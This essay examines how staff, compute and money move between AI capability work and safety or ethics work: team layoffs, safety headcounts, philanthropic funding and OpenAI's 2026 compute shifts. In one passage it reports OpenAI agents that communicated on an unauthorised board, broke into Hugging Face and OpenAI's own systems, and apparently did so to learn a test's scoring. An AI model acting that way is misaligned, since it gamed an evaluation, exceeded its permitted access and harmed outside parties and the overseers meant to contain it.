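*Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (Schiffer and Newton, 2023), an article in the newsletter Platformer, describes the last months of the Ethics and Society team, using interviews with employees and a recording of a meeting. Microsoft also had an Office of Responsible AI, which wrote rules and principles, but a former employee said that people read those principles without knowing how they applied to their own work. Ethics and Society, a group of engineers, designers and philosophers, showed them how and created rules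 where none existed. It designed a role-playing game called Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harms a product could cause. Later it looked for risks in Microsoft's plan to put OpenAI's technology into all its products.

One of those products was Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E. In a 2022 memo, the team warned that a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced pictures almost impossible to tell from the artist's own. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for their work. Employees said Microsoft did neither and launched the tool in test countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both statements can be true if Microsoft made other, smaller changes.

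In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of its ethics team to other parts of the company. In the recorded meeting, John Montgomery, the corporate vice president of AI, attributed the decision to strong pressure from the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, to take OpenAI's newest models and "move them into customers hands at a very high speed". An employee asked him to reconsider because of the harm the company had already done to society. Montgomery refused, but he promised that the team would survive and that more of its work would happen inside product teams. The few who remained struggled to carry out their plans. On 6 March 2023 Montgomery told them on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all.

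Microsoft replied that its overall investment in responsible AI was increasing, and that the number of people doing this work had grown over the previous six years, both in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. It gave no figures, and the six years began well before Ethics and Society reached its largest size, so the statement could be true even if the total had fallen since 2020. According to *Microsoft eliminates its ethics and society unit*, the company also kept groups that advise senior leaders and help put responsible AI tools into its cloud services.

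### Money, speed and unwelcome findings

A shortage of money is one possible explanation. Microsoft closed the team during a round of 10,000 job cuts, which it blamed on the economic downturn, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Axes AI Ethics And Society Team As Part Of Mass Layoffs*. But the largest cut to the team came in October, before those layoffs began in January, and Montgomery gave speed as the reason for it.

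The savings were also very small. If each of the last seven members cost $300,000 a year (an assumption, since Microsoft published no figure), closing the team saved $2.1 million a year, about 0.02 percent of the $11 billion Microsoft had by then invested in OpenAI. An ethics review that caused a delay could cost far more. Microsoft told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year, or about $38 million a week. If a review delayed a one-point gain by a week, the lost revenue would be about 18 times the team's annual cost.

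A company may also remove people because it dislikes what they find. In 2020 Google fired Timnit Gebru, a leader of its ethical AI team, after a dispute over a paper critical of large language models. Google said she had resigned. In early 2021 it fired her co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company. Google is very unlikely to have needed the money it saved on their salaries. According to Platformer, several more of the department's leaders then left, and Google lost credibility on responsible AI.

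In November 2023, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to its generative AI group, which builds products. This looks more like Microsoft's first cut. If the members now work on improving those products, ethics work has lost staff to capability development. If they still look for unfair or dangerous behaviour, ethics work may have lost very little, and they may even have more influence on the people who build the models.

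Speed is the best-supported explanation for what Microsoft did, because Montgomery gave it privately to his own staff. But he was one manager explaining an unpopular decision, and he had a reason to blame his superiors. The memo about artists somewhat supports the other explanation, that the team's findings were unwelcome. A written warning can embarrass a company if it comes out in court, and Getty Images sued Stability AI over the use of its pictures a month before Microsoft closed the team. The two explanations overlap, since the findings a product manager least wants to hear are often those that would delay a launch.

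If speed was the reason, a larger budget would probably not have saved the team. Ethics work and product development were competing for time before a release, and even a rich company can run short of time.

### What ethics workers told interviewers

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) found similar pressure at other technology companies. The researchers interviewed 25 people by video for 30 to 70 minutes each. Most had worked on responsible AI, and four worked in machine learning without that focus. Their employers included consulting and technology firms ranging from about 6,000 employees to hundreds of thousands. The researchers had contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

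The ethics workers mostly found their colleagues agreeable, but they struggled because product managers controlled the money and the schedule. Someone who wanted to replace a faulty dataset, relabel an old one or test a model for fairness sometimes had to persuade a product team to pay for it from the project's budget. This is direct competition for resources, even though the work may need no extra chips.

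Launch dates made the competition worse. One interviewee, whom the researchers call Sam, said that teams were open to her suggestions but felt they had no time for them before launch. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when a major change would mean redoing work. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined a project at the design stage. Early advice can take an ethics worker as long as late advice, but it takes much less time for everyone else involved.

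Companies judged their teams on measures such as revenue and monthly users, and ethics workers struggled to produce numbers as persuasive. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement said his job was to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down. He never saw convincing proof of this. Engineers given a tool for measuring fairness asked whether they needed a score of 80 or 85 percent, and often there was no clear answer. Some product teams also expected fairness work to impose an alignment tax by making their models less accurate. Dave, who had worked on trust and safety, often encountered this fear but did not find that his suggestions reduced accuracy in practice.

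Some interviewees adapted by describing ethical problems as quality problems. One, called Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help make a better product. Microsoft's team similarly warned that complaints from artists would damage the company's brand. This approach probably works well for faults that customers notice. It is less useful when a product harms people who don't pay for it, or when the best advice is not to use AI for a feature, as several interviewees had sometimes concluded.

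Frequent reorganisations did further damage. The intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier teams had tried. Ethics workers had little formal authority and relied on personal relationships with engineers and managers, so each reorganisation could undo months of work even if nobody lost a job. Speaking up was also risky for their careers, particularly for people from marginalised groups. Dave left one company because he expected to have to blow the whistle there one day, without any protection.

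The interviews can't show how common these problems are, because the researchers told people they were interested in barriers and challenges, which probably attracted those who had met some. But they cite a survey with similar results, in which 80 percent of the participating algorithm auditors had made recommendations that nobody carried out. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six people are too few to generalise from, but their replies are a reason to doubt that ethics work reaches every product team.

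A few companies had started to require an impact assessment at the beginning of each project, with a committee to review sensitive uses. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*, a policy brief based on the study, argues that regulation could give leaders a reason to put ethics first and could protect the people who raise concerns. Regulation could also ease the competition for time, because a manager would gain no advantage over rivals by skipping a review that every company must complete before release. Interviewees thought that fines would get leaders' attention, although some feared clumsy rules, such as one requiring every platform to collect demographic information about its users.

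### The estimate of 373 safety staff

For her Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) tried to find out how many people the leading companies employ to make AI safe. The companies would not tell her, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm. It identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4 percent of the companies' more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic employed 119 of them.

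Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety-related work. It defined this work broadly, to include alignment, security and preventing chatbots from sending users into psychosis. It also counted some people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, who earn rewards for reporting faults. These choices could make the estimate too high, but Glass.ai would also have missed anyone whose public profile didn't mention safety.

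OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low but gave no figures of their own. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams, "not siloed into one function", and that 119 materially understated the number of people who work daily to reduce risks from advanced AI. Google DeepMind also described safety staff across the company. xAI did not answer. The three companies' objection is reasonable, since an engineer who spends half of each week on safeguards does safety work without belonging to a safety team. It would be more convincing if any of the companies had said how many such engineers they have.

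Counts that use other definitions give very different results:

| Count | Who is included | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A 2025 count of the AI safety field | Technical safety researchers, in full-time equivalents | 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI |
| Glass.ai, March 2026 | Anyone who appears from public sources to work full time on safety | 373 at four companies, 119 of them at Anthropic |
| A survey of companies, July 2026 | Technical safety staff, each counted once in their main team | "10+" at Z.ai; no number from any other company |

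The first count comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which counts 604 technical researchers in the whole field, including non-profit groups and universities. If both counts are roughly right, most of the people Glass.ai found at Google DeepMind and OpenAI either joined after the 2025 count or do something other than technical safety research, such as protecting current products. The survey is part of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, grades AI companies. Five companies answered it. The Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta only named teams. The institute also found no evidence that xAI, which did not take part, had a meaningful safety team.

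The 3.4 percent is a share of all employees, many of whom do not work on capability either. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, classified the companies' open jobs in early March 2026. Sales and related work made up 31 percent of openings at Anthropic and 28 percent at OpenAI, up from 17 and 18 percent a year earlier. Research made up 12 percent at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. The mix of openings may differ a good deal from the mix of current staff. But if a fifth of the 11,000 employees, or 2,200 people, did research of some kind, and all 373 safety staff were among them, safety staff would make up 17 percent of researchers.

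A growing sales department can reduce safety's share of a company's staff without taking anyone from safety research. To determine whether other hiring displaced safety staff, one would need to know who left safety teams, what they did next, and whether the company refused to replace them so that it could hire others. No public count includes this information.

Headcount is also only a rough guide to what a team achieves. Olson notes that one person was the main author of Anthropic's constitution, the 84 pages of principles for its Claude models. She presents this as evidence that the company invests little in safety, but it also shows that a single employee can influence every conversation a model has. At Google DeepMind, a core team of about a dozen people did most of the work on protein folding that won a Nobel Prize.

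### OpenAI's disputed reorganisation

In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team, less than two years after creating it to promote the company's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that all seven members moved to other teams. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" but had left by August.

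A larger dispute concerns OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denied this, and Constantin (2026) sets out both accounts in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The newspaper reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biology and cyberattacks. OpenAI said that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The accounts differ mainly on whether people in this arrangement still form a team.

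Nobody seems to have lost a job, so a count of safety staff might not have changed. The original Constantin article argued that no single team now saw the whole picture. This could matter when risks combine, for example if a model used its hacking skills to steal data about a dangerous virus. OpenAI would answer that Jain oversees all the relevant leaders. Whether that is enough depends on how much time and staff she has to compare their findings, and on whether she can stop a release.

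OpenAI probably did not make the change because it was short of money. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) describes it as part of a restructuring, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its annual revenue had grown from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). OpenAI also reassigned engineers to safety work that year, so the reorganisation is not evidence that safety lost staff overall.

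OpenAI has recently lost experienced people, including its ethics chief, Chloe Bakalar, and the safety leader Johannes Heidecke, according to ETV Bharat. In October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and publicly criticised the company for fixing problems only after they appeared. He felt that he should have stayed to fight for change but that the company's pace made this nearly impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. OpenAI fired three other safety researchers at about the same time, as thezvi notes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Ethics workers had made a similar complaint to Ali and colleagues three years earlier, although OpenAI had far more money and a more prominent safety programme than most companies.

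### What a count of embedded work would need

A company that wants credit for safety work outside its safety teams would have to count hours instead of people:

full-time equivalents = total hours spent on safety each week / hours in a full working week

Suppose company A has 50 full-time safety researchers. Company B has only 10, but each of its 1,000 engineers spends two hours of a 40-hour week on safety. The engineers contribute 2,000 hours a week, or 50 full-time equivalents, so company B has 60 in total. A count of dedicated staff would make company A look five times as committed, although company B does more safety work. If company B's engineers drop their safety tasks for half the year because of launches, its total falls to an average of 35. A dedicated team can also lose time to launches, but its members have no product of their own to finish.

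The company would therefore need records from ordinary weeks and from the weeks before a launch. It could ask a random sample of employees to log their hours, then check the logs against project records, since people may exaggerate work that their employer wants to advertise. The Future of Life Institute's survey would have missed this work even if every company had answered it fully, because it assigned each person to one main team. That method avoids counting anyone twice but leaves out an engineer who spends a day a week on safety.

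Someone would also have to decide what counts as safety work. An engineer who stops a chatbot from inventing sources makes it more honest and easier to sell. A company could count such mixed work as capability work, as Anthropic did with compute, but publish the hours separately. Readers who prefer a broader definition could then add them to the safety total. The company would need to keep the same rule from year to year, or a change of definition could look like a change in staffing.

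Hours alone would not show whether product teams listened to the ethics staff. Microsoft said that people in its product teams were responsible for applying its principles, and it could have supported the claim by publishing how many launches those people had delayed or changed. A company could report the same figure for its central team before a reorganisation and for its embedded staff afterwards. If the number of reviews stayed the same but almost none now delayed a product, the embedded staff might have found problems earlier, or they might have lost the power to insist on changes. An outside auditor could tell which had happened by reading a sample of the reviews and checking what the product teams did about them.

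## Safety funding outside the companies

A safety team inside a company can lose staff or chips whenever its managers need them for a product. A researcher funded by a government or foundation doesn't depend on those managers, and the grant rarely uses money that would otherwise have gone into a stronger model. But the researcher still needs chips and colleagues that AI companies also want, and some of the grant money comes from those companies. The funding totals below are mostly for research on catastrophic risks, while the older counts of research papers also include work on fairness.

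### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 to fund alignment research in many countries. It started with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The project offered grants of up to £1 million and a total of up to £5 million in Amazon Web Services cloud computing credits. The announcement does not make clear whether the credits were part of the £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Anthropic also gave compute.

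By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Other backers included Microsoft, Canadian and Australian government institutes, two British public research funders and philanthropic groups such as Schmidt Sciences. If the AWS credits are counted in the £27 million, they make up at most 19 percent of it, slightly less than OpenAI's share.

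How much each contribution takes from capability development depends on what the donor would otherwise have done with it. A philanthropic group that supports science would probably have paid for other science. The public funders support many kinds of research, so some of their money might have gone to university work on stronger models. OpenAI could have bought chips with its £5.6 million (about $7.5 million), but at its end-of-2025 rate it earned that much in about three hours. The donated compute competes most directly, because Anthropic's customers already want more compute than it has. Any chip time it gives outside researchers must come from those customers or from its own research.

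More than 800 groups from 466 institutions applied. The institute shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, about one for every 13 applicants. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the company's grant as funding more of the proposals that experts had already reviewed, without influencing the selection. If so, the grant paid for research that would otherwise have gone unfunded. City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* questions how independent a programme can be when it relies so heavily on companies. In February 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round for the summer, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026.

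The 60 projects range from mathematics to cognitive science. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, both using ordinary language that people can inspect. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying which rules and incentives would keep AI systems under control.

A third project, at Stanford, could speed up capability development. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing an optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's numbers during training. They want its results to follow a known probability distribution, so that developers can better predict what kind of model they will get and steer it towards safer behaviour. They will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. If it does and they publish the method, every AI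 company can use it to get more from its chips.

### Philanthropic and public money

Outside funding for safety is growing rapidly. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports Coefficient Giving's own totals as of September 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, estimates the giving of 13 philanthropic funders, and the newsletter ChinaTalk has a rougher estimate for the West as a whole.

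| Estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, September 2026 | Its own commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field | $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, over $1 billion expected in 2026 |
| Manifund, November 2026 | 13 philanthropic funders, AI safety only, with some double counting | About $566 million in 2025, $1.85 billion expected in 2026 |
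| ChinaTalk, autumn 2026 | Western philanthropy for AI safety | $250–600 million a year |
| AI Security Institute, February 2026 | The Alignment Project, with public, philanthropic and company money | £27 million (about $36 million) |

Coefficient's plans for 2026 alone exceed the top of ChinaTalk's range, so that estimate is probably out of date. Manifund's total for 2026 is also uncertain. It includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers biological threats and young people's safety as well as the safety of models. By November it had not published a list of the grants. Coefficient also reports commitments, which can last for years. A recent $68 million grant to Epoch AI covers three years.

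Manifund's table leaves out government funding, which is hard to add because governments often pool their money with other funders', as in the Alignment Project. The AI Security Institute also employs more than 100 technical staff, whose work would not appear in a table of grants.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, mostly for work other than safety. If safety took about 4 percent, an estimate based on the July figures, Anthropic used roughly $400 million of compute on it that quarter. The 13 funders expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026, or about $460 million in an average quarter. A single company may therefore spend almost as much on compute alone for its safety research as all these funders give.

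A ratio of AI spending to philanthropic safety funding means little unless both numbers come from sources that show what was counted. In Forbes India's *Change agents*, Tuna speaks of "hundreds of billions of dollars" going into making AI more capable. Dividing even $200 billion by the philanthropic total of $1.85 billion gives more than a hundred to one. But spending on AI includes data centres that serve customers, and the philanthropic total leaves out safety research that companies and governments pay for themselves.

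### China's missing donors

China has the private wealth for a similar system but lacks the legal route. ChinaTalk counts 539 billionaires there and argues that one or two of them could finance a sizable field of independent safety research. But under the Charity Law of 2016, charities have to register, accept government supervision and work under Communist Party leadership. Most donations go to causes the state already approves of, such as health and education.

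Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap. Another 2016 law requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public security authorities oversee the system. Before this law, many Chinese non-profits received 80 to 90 percent of their funding from abroad. Within a few years, they received about the same share from inside China.

State-backed institutions therefore do much of the safety work. The Shanghai AI Lab has a dedicated safety programme and produces about a tenth of the papers in one database of Chinese safety research, but it also develops the InternLM family of models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence trains models as well. ChinaTalk argues that safety has to compete for resources with everything else these institutions do. Their safety researchers are in much the same position as Leike's team at OpenAI, because the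 managers who set their budgets also have models to build. Only the budgets would show whether building models has actually taken money from safety research.

### Counting research papers

The best-known count of AI safety papers is in *The state of global AI safety research*, which Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory published in 2024. It found about 30,000 safety papers from 2017 to 2022, or 2 percent of all AI papers. The yearly number grew by 315 percent over the period.

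ETO's *How we define AI safety* explains that, to make the count, its researchers defined AI safety and had staff test the definition by labelling articles. They then trained a program to find matching articles in a database of about 260 million. The definition was deliberately broad and included algorithmic fairness and gender bias. The count left out papers published only in Chinese and all unpublished company research. Semafor points out that ETO's parent centre had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder with a strong interest in the subject.

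The 2 percent can look like evidence that capability research was crowding out safety. But safety papers were growing faster than the field. The number of all AI papers rose by 132 percent over the same years, according to ETO's *Research Almanac*:

growth of safety's share = (1 + 3.15) / (1 + 1.32) = 1.79

Safety's share of AI papers rose by nearly 80 percent between 2017 and 2022 but was still tiny. *Still a drop in the bucket*, an update from ETO, found about 45,000 safety papers from 2018 to 2023, again about 2 percent of all AI papers.

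*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a newer count, uses a narrower definition of safety but reports a larger share. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts, with fairness as a separate category. Safety's share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, with one of the 2026 conferences still to come. The two counts can't form a single series because these conferences publish only a small, prestigious part of AI research.

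Safety papers do not seem to have taken places from other papers. The conferences accept 20 to 30 percent of submissions, so they accept more papers when researchers submit more. They accepted about 2,700 papers on other subjects in 2019, and only two of them accepted about 11,000 in 2026.

Donors don't account for most of the growth either. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a safety organisation or funder that the researchers tracked, compared with only 150 of 954 in 2026. The search missed some links, but ordinary university or company budgets presumably paid for most of the other papers. Conferences also accept much work that is of little use against serious risks, so the rise in numbers may overstate the progress.

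### Shared markets for researchers and chips

A foundation can fund safety work without an AI company's money, but it may still want the company's employees. Coefficient urges the groups it funds to consider paying higher salaries to compete for the best people. It also thinks many staff at leading AI companies could achieve more by founding their own safety projects, and it offers to fund those projects. If an engineer leaves a training team to start one, capability development loses a worker but no money. If a safety researcher leaves, the grant only moves safety work from one employer to another, although the researcher may have more freedom in the new job.

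Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, worth $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is a base and that the rest depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute the work needs. Resolution pays well above academic and non-profit norms but will not match the equity that leading companies give their staff, so it is more likely to draw people from universities than from AI companies.

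Governments can lose safety researchers too. Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, was chief scientist of the AI Security Institute when it launched the Alignment Project. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, says that the government safety institutes in the US and UK have struggled to keep staff, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. More philanthropic money may make it harder for them to do so. There are few experienced safety researchers (a 2025 count found 604 technical ones), so a large grant can easily draw people away from other safety work.

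Academics have long lacked the compute to study the largest models. Semafor predicted in 2024 that safety researchers who wanted that much compute would have to work for the companies. In making its gift to the Alignment Project, OpenAI wrote that companies like itself are uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute. It added that independent researchers are often just as well placed to do other kinds of work, such as theory.

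Donors have tried to narrow the gap. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife, Lori, give computing capacity to scientists and universities, according to Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026). Thinking Machines offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models, according to its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026).

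Such gifts can support a great deal of some kinds of research but very little of others. Assuming an hour on a chip costs $3, though prices vary, the Alignment Project's £5 million in AWS credits would buy about 2.2 million hours. Divided equally among 60 projects, each would get about 37,000 hours, enough to run four chips for a year. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers needed only about 800 hours for training, but harder faults might require 1.5 million hours, or about two-thirds of all the credits.

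Resolution plans no large training runs, but it will spend some of its grant on renting chips and buying output from AI companies' models. That money will become revenue for AI developers or chip suppliers, who can invest it in stronger models. The amounts are far too small to affect chip prices much. Outside funding probably affects capability development more through hiring.

### Fairness and catastrophic risk

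Ethics researchers also compete with one another. Project Tailwind, Coefficient's programme for new safety organisations, offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Coefficient automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, so a group that wants to audit loan-scoring programs for racial bias can't get this money.

That puts the group at a disadvantage, but it isn't displacement. Moskovitz and Tuna have given more to global health than to any other cause, and about half of the $2 billion that Coefficient expects to give away in 2026 will go to global health charities. If Coefficient stopped funding AI safety, it would more likely spend the money on global health work, such as malaria nets, than on fairness audits.

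The rivalry is stronger when one donor funds both from a fixed budget. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026 on health, jobs, children's safety, biological threats and the safety of models. Money it spends on biological threats can't go to people who lose their jobs. But both can gain when the total grows, and the planned $1 billion is far more than the roughly $7.6 million the foundation gave away in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large donor, has divided its 2026 funding round into tracks. The Fairness track received $8 million of the $63 million, though a track's name is only a rough guide to what its projects do.

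The two sides also dispute what counts as "safety". Semafor reported that the term's meaning had widened from threats to humanity's existence to include bias and labour issues, which some safety researchers criticised and others welcomed. The definition affects who can apply for funding. If a government reserved $100 million for AI safety, a narrow definition would exclude fairness researchers, while a broad one would let them apply, and every grant they won would leave less for research on loss of control.

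Some projects serve research on both fairness and catastrophic risks. A method for explaining a model's answers could reveal racial bias in one case and deception in another. Chen and colleagues' agents used the same procedure for social bias and privacy violations as for power seeking. So there is good evidence that the two kinds of research compete for particular grants, but not that fairness research has less funding as a result. A better test would track fairness researchers' total funding during the years when funding for research on catastrophic risks grew fastest.

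### Money for both safety and capability

Much future safety funding will come from wealth that capability development has created. Berger expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, depending on stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of that would go to causes other than safety. *AI safety philanthropic capital* forecasts about $6.8 billion a year for safety, strictly defined, but this figure depends heavily on guesses about how much the new donors will give and when they can sell their shares.

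An Anthropic employee who sells shares and gives the money to a safety group takes nothing from Anthropic, because the shares only change owners. But the size of the gift depends on the share price. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80 percent of their value within two years. Donors who own their shares would have much less to give, and the companies might cut their own safety budgets at the same time, so safety work would lose money along with capability work.

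Donors have also paid for capability while trying to pay for safety. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit organisation in 2017. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the organisation listed $51 million in expenses for all of 2018, so the gift was large for its time. Moskovitz also joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Both companies presented themselves as focused on safety when they received the money, and both went on to build some of the world's most capable models. The couple have moved their Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025, into a non-profit vehicle so that any large return will go to philanthropy. The investment may therefore have helped capability first, though its returns could fund safety work later.

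Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI, to work on safety and capabilities together. SSI has reportedly raised $8 billion, including $5 billion from the chip company Nvidia (Singh, 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). The company says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and that it will advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them.

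SSI's $8 billion is more than four times what Manifund's 13 funders expect to give in 2026, so any total depends heavily on whether it counts as safety funding. All of it would count under SSI's own description, but most of it might not under Anthropic's rule of counting mixed work as capability. To decide, outsiders would need to know what SSI's researchers work on.

SSI's investors expect a return, which they will probably get only if SSI builds something very capable. Nvidia may also get some of its money back sooner through chip orders. Without SSI, these investors would probably have bought shares in another AI company rather than funded university alignment research. Sutskever's safety researchers may therefore have gained a great deal of money without taking any from other safety groups, but the investment also gave the leading AI companies another well-funded competitor.

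## Compute and engineers moved to safety work in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both postponed training runs and moved engineers to safety and security work. This is the clearest evidence of resources moving between capability development and ethics work, because the companies partly described what one side gave up and the other gained. The staff transfers look real, but the chips are harder to trace. When OpenAI restricted work on its most capable model in August, most of the chips taken from it went to training and experiments on other models. The evidence covers safety research and computer security, but not fairness audits or the care of datasets.

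### The breach of Hugging Face and OpenAI's pause

OpenAI slowed down after its own agents attacked another company. Between 11 and 13 July, agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring program worked. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), points out that the agents did not try to manipulate people, but took other actions that clearly went against the values OpenAI had taught them.

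On 20 July OpenAI discovered that agents had also compromised its own research systems. It shut down the service that runs its training jobs and restored it with many new restrictions. OpenAI did much less reinforcement learning while teams rebuilt their work to fit these restrictions, and for two weeks it did none on the newest models intended for release. The company announced this on 18 August, saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports. Its largest planned training run did not restart until 28 August.

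Pausing a training run helps safety research only if the freed chips run safety tests, rather than train a different model, serve customers or stand idle. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) charts the compute used for reinforcement learning during these weeks. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the compute used on Astra, the company's strongest model, went to tests of the new safety and security measures. Safety work therefore got most of the compute still used on Astra, though that total was much smaller than before. OpenAI also needed the tests to resume normal training, so they served capability research too.

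OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than seven weeks after it found the damage to its own systems.

### Where Astra's chips went

On 7 August OpenAI saw early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety rules, and it confirmed this on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person directing each step. From 7 August OpenAI let researchers run Astra only in higher-security environments, where many could no longer do their planned work.

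Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall. OpenAI published only percentages, but these are enough to calculate the relative amounts. If Astra-class models had 100 chips before the restrictions, they lost 59.2, and the other models gained 85 percent of that, or 50.3. Since 50.3 chips were a 17.2 percent increase, the other models must have started with about 293.

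| Models | Chips before 7 August, if Astra had 100 | Chips in the following week |
|---|---|---|
| Astra class | 100 | 41 |
| All others | 293 | 343 |
| Total | 393 | 384 |

Astra's share of total compute fell from about 25 to 11 percent, but total compute fell by only about 2 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* concludes that the compute "moved rather than stopped".

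Most of this compute probably moved within capability research. OpenAI says that training and experiments on other models replaced work on Astra, and it heard anecdotally that researchers had found new uses for the chips. But the chart sorts chips by model, so some of the extra experiments on other models may have been safety research. The chart also covers only the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed, so the missing 2 percent could have gone to customers or safety teams, or gone unused.

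The restriction still limited OpenAI's research, even though the chips stayed busy. Before 7 August researchers could have used the same chips on other models, but they chose Astra, presumably because they expected to learn more from it. The limit might satisfy a regulator who wants to slow the most dangerous work, but it doesn't help a safety researcher who needs chips unless a manager also assigns the freed chips to the safety team. OpenAI similarly writes that debates about the pace of AI should cover what happens to the compute affected by new controls.

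### The 5 to 10 percent

OpenAI also deliberately moved some compute to safety. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review in September that the shift amounted to 5 to 10 percent of compute. If he meant all of OpenAI's compute, the transfer was very large. The company used an estimated 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so it would have moved 0.5 to 1.5 percent of the world's supply. The shift would also have been a quarter to a half of the 20 percent that many people thought OpenAI had promised in 2023.

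Monitoring might account for all of the transferred compute. If between a quarter and a half of OpenAI's compute ran monitored models, monitoring would take 5 to 10 percent of the company's total at the 20 percent overhead it estimated in August. That would still be a real transfer, since the chips could have done other work, but they would be used to monitor capability research rather than to study how to align a model. Altman said that the compute had gone to both monitoring and alignment research. The split matters because a manager can cut alignment research as soon as the emergency is over, but can't easily cut monitoring while the monitored work continues.

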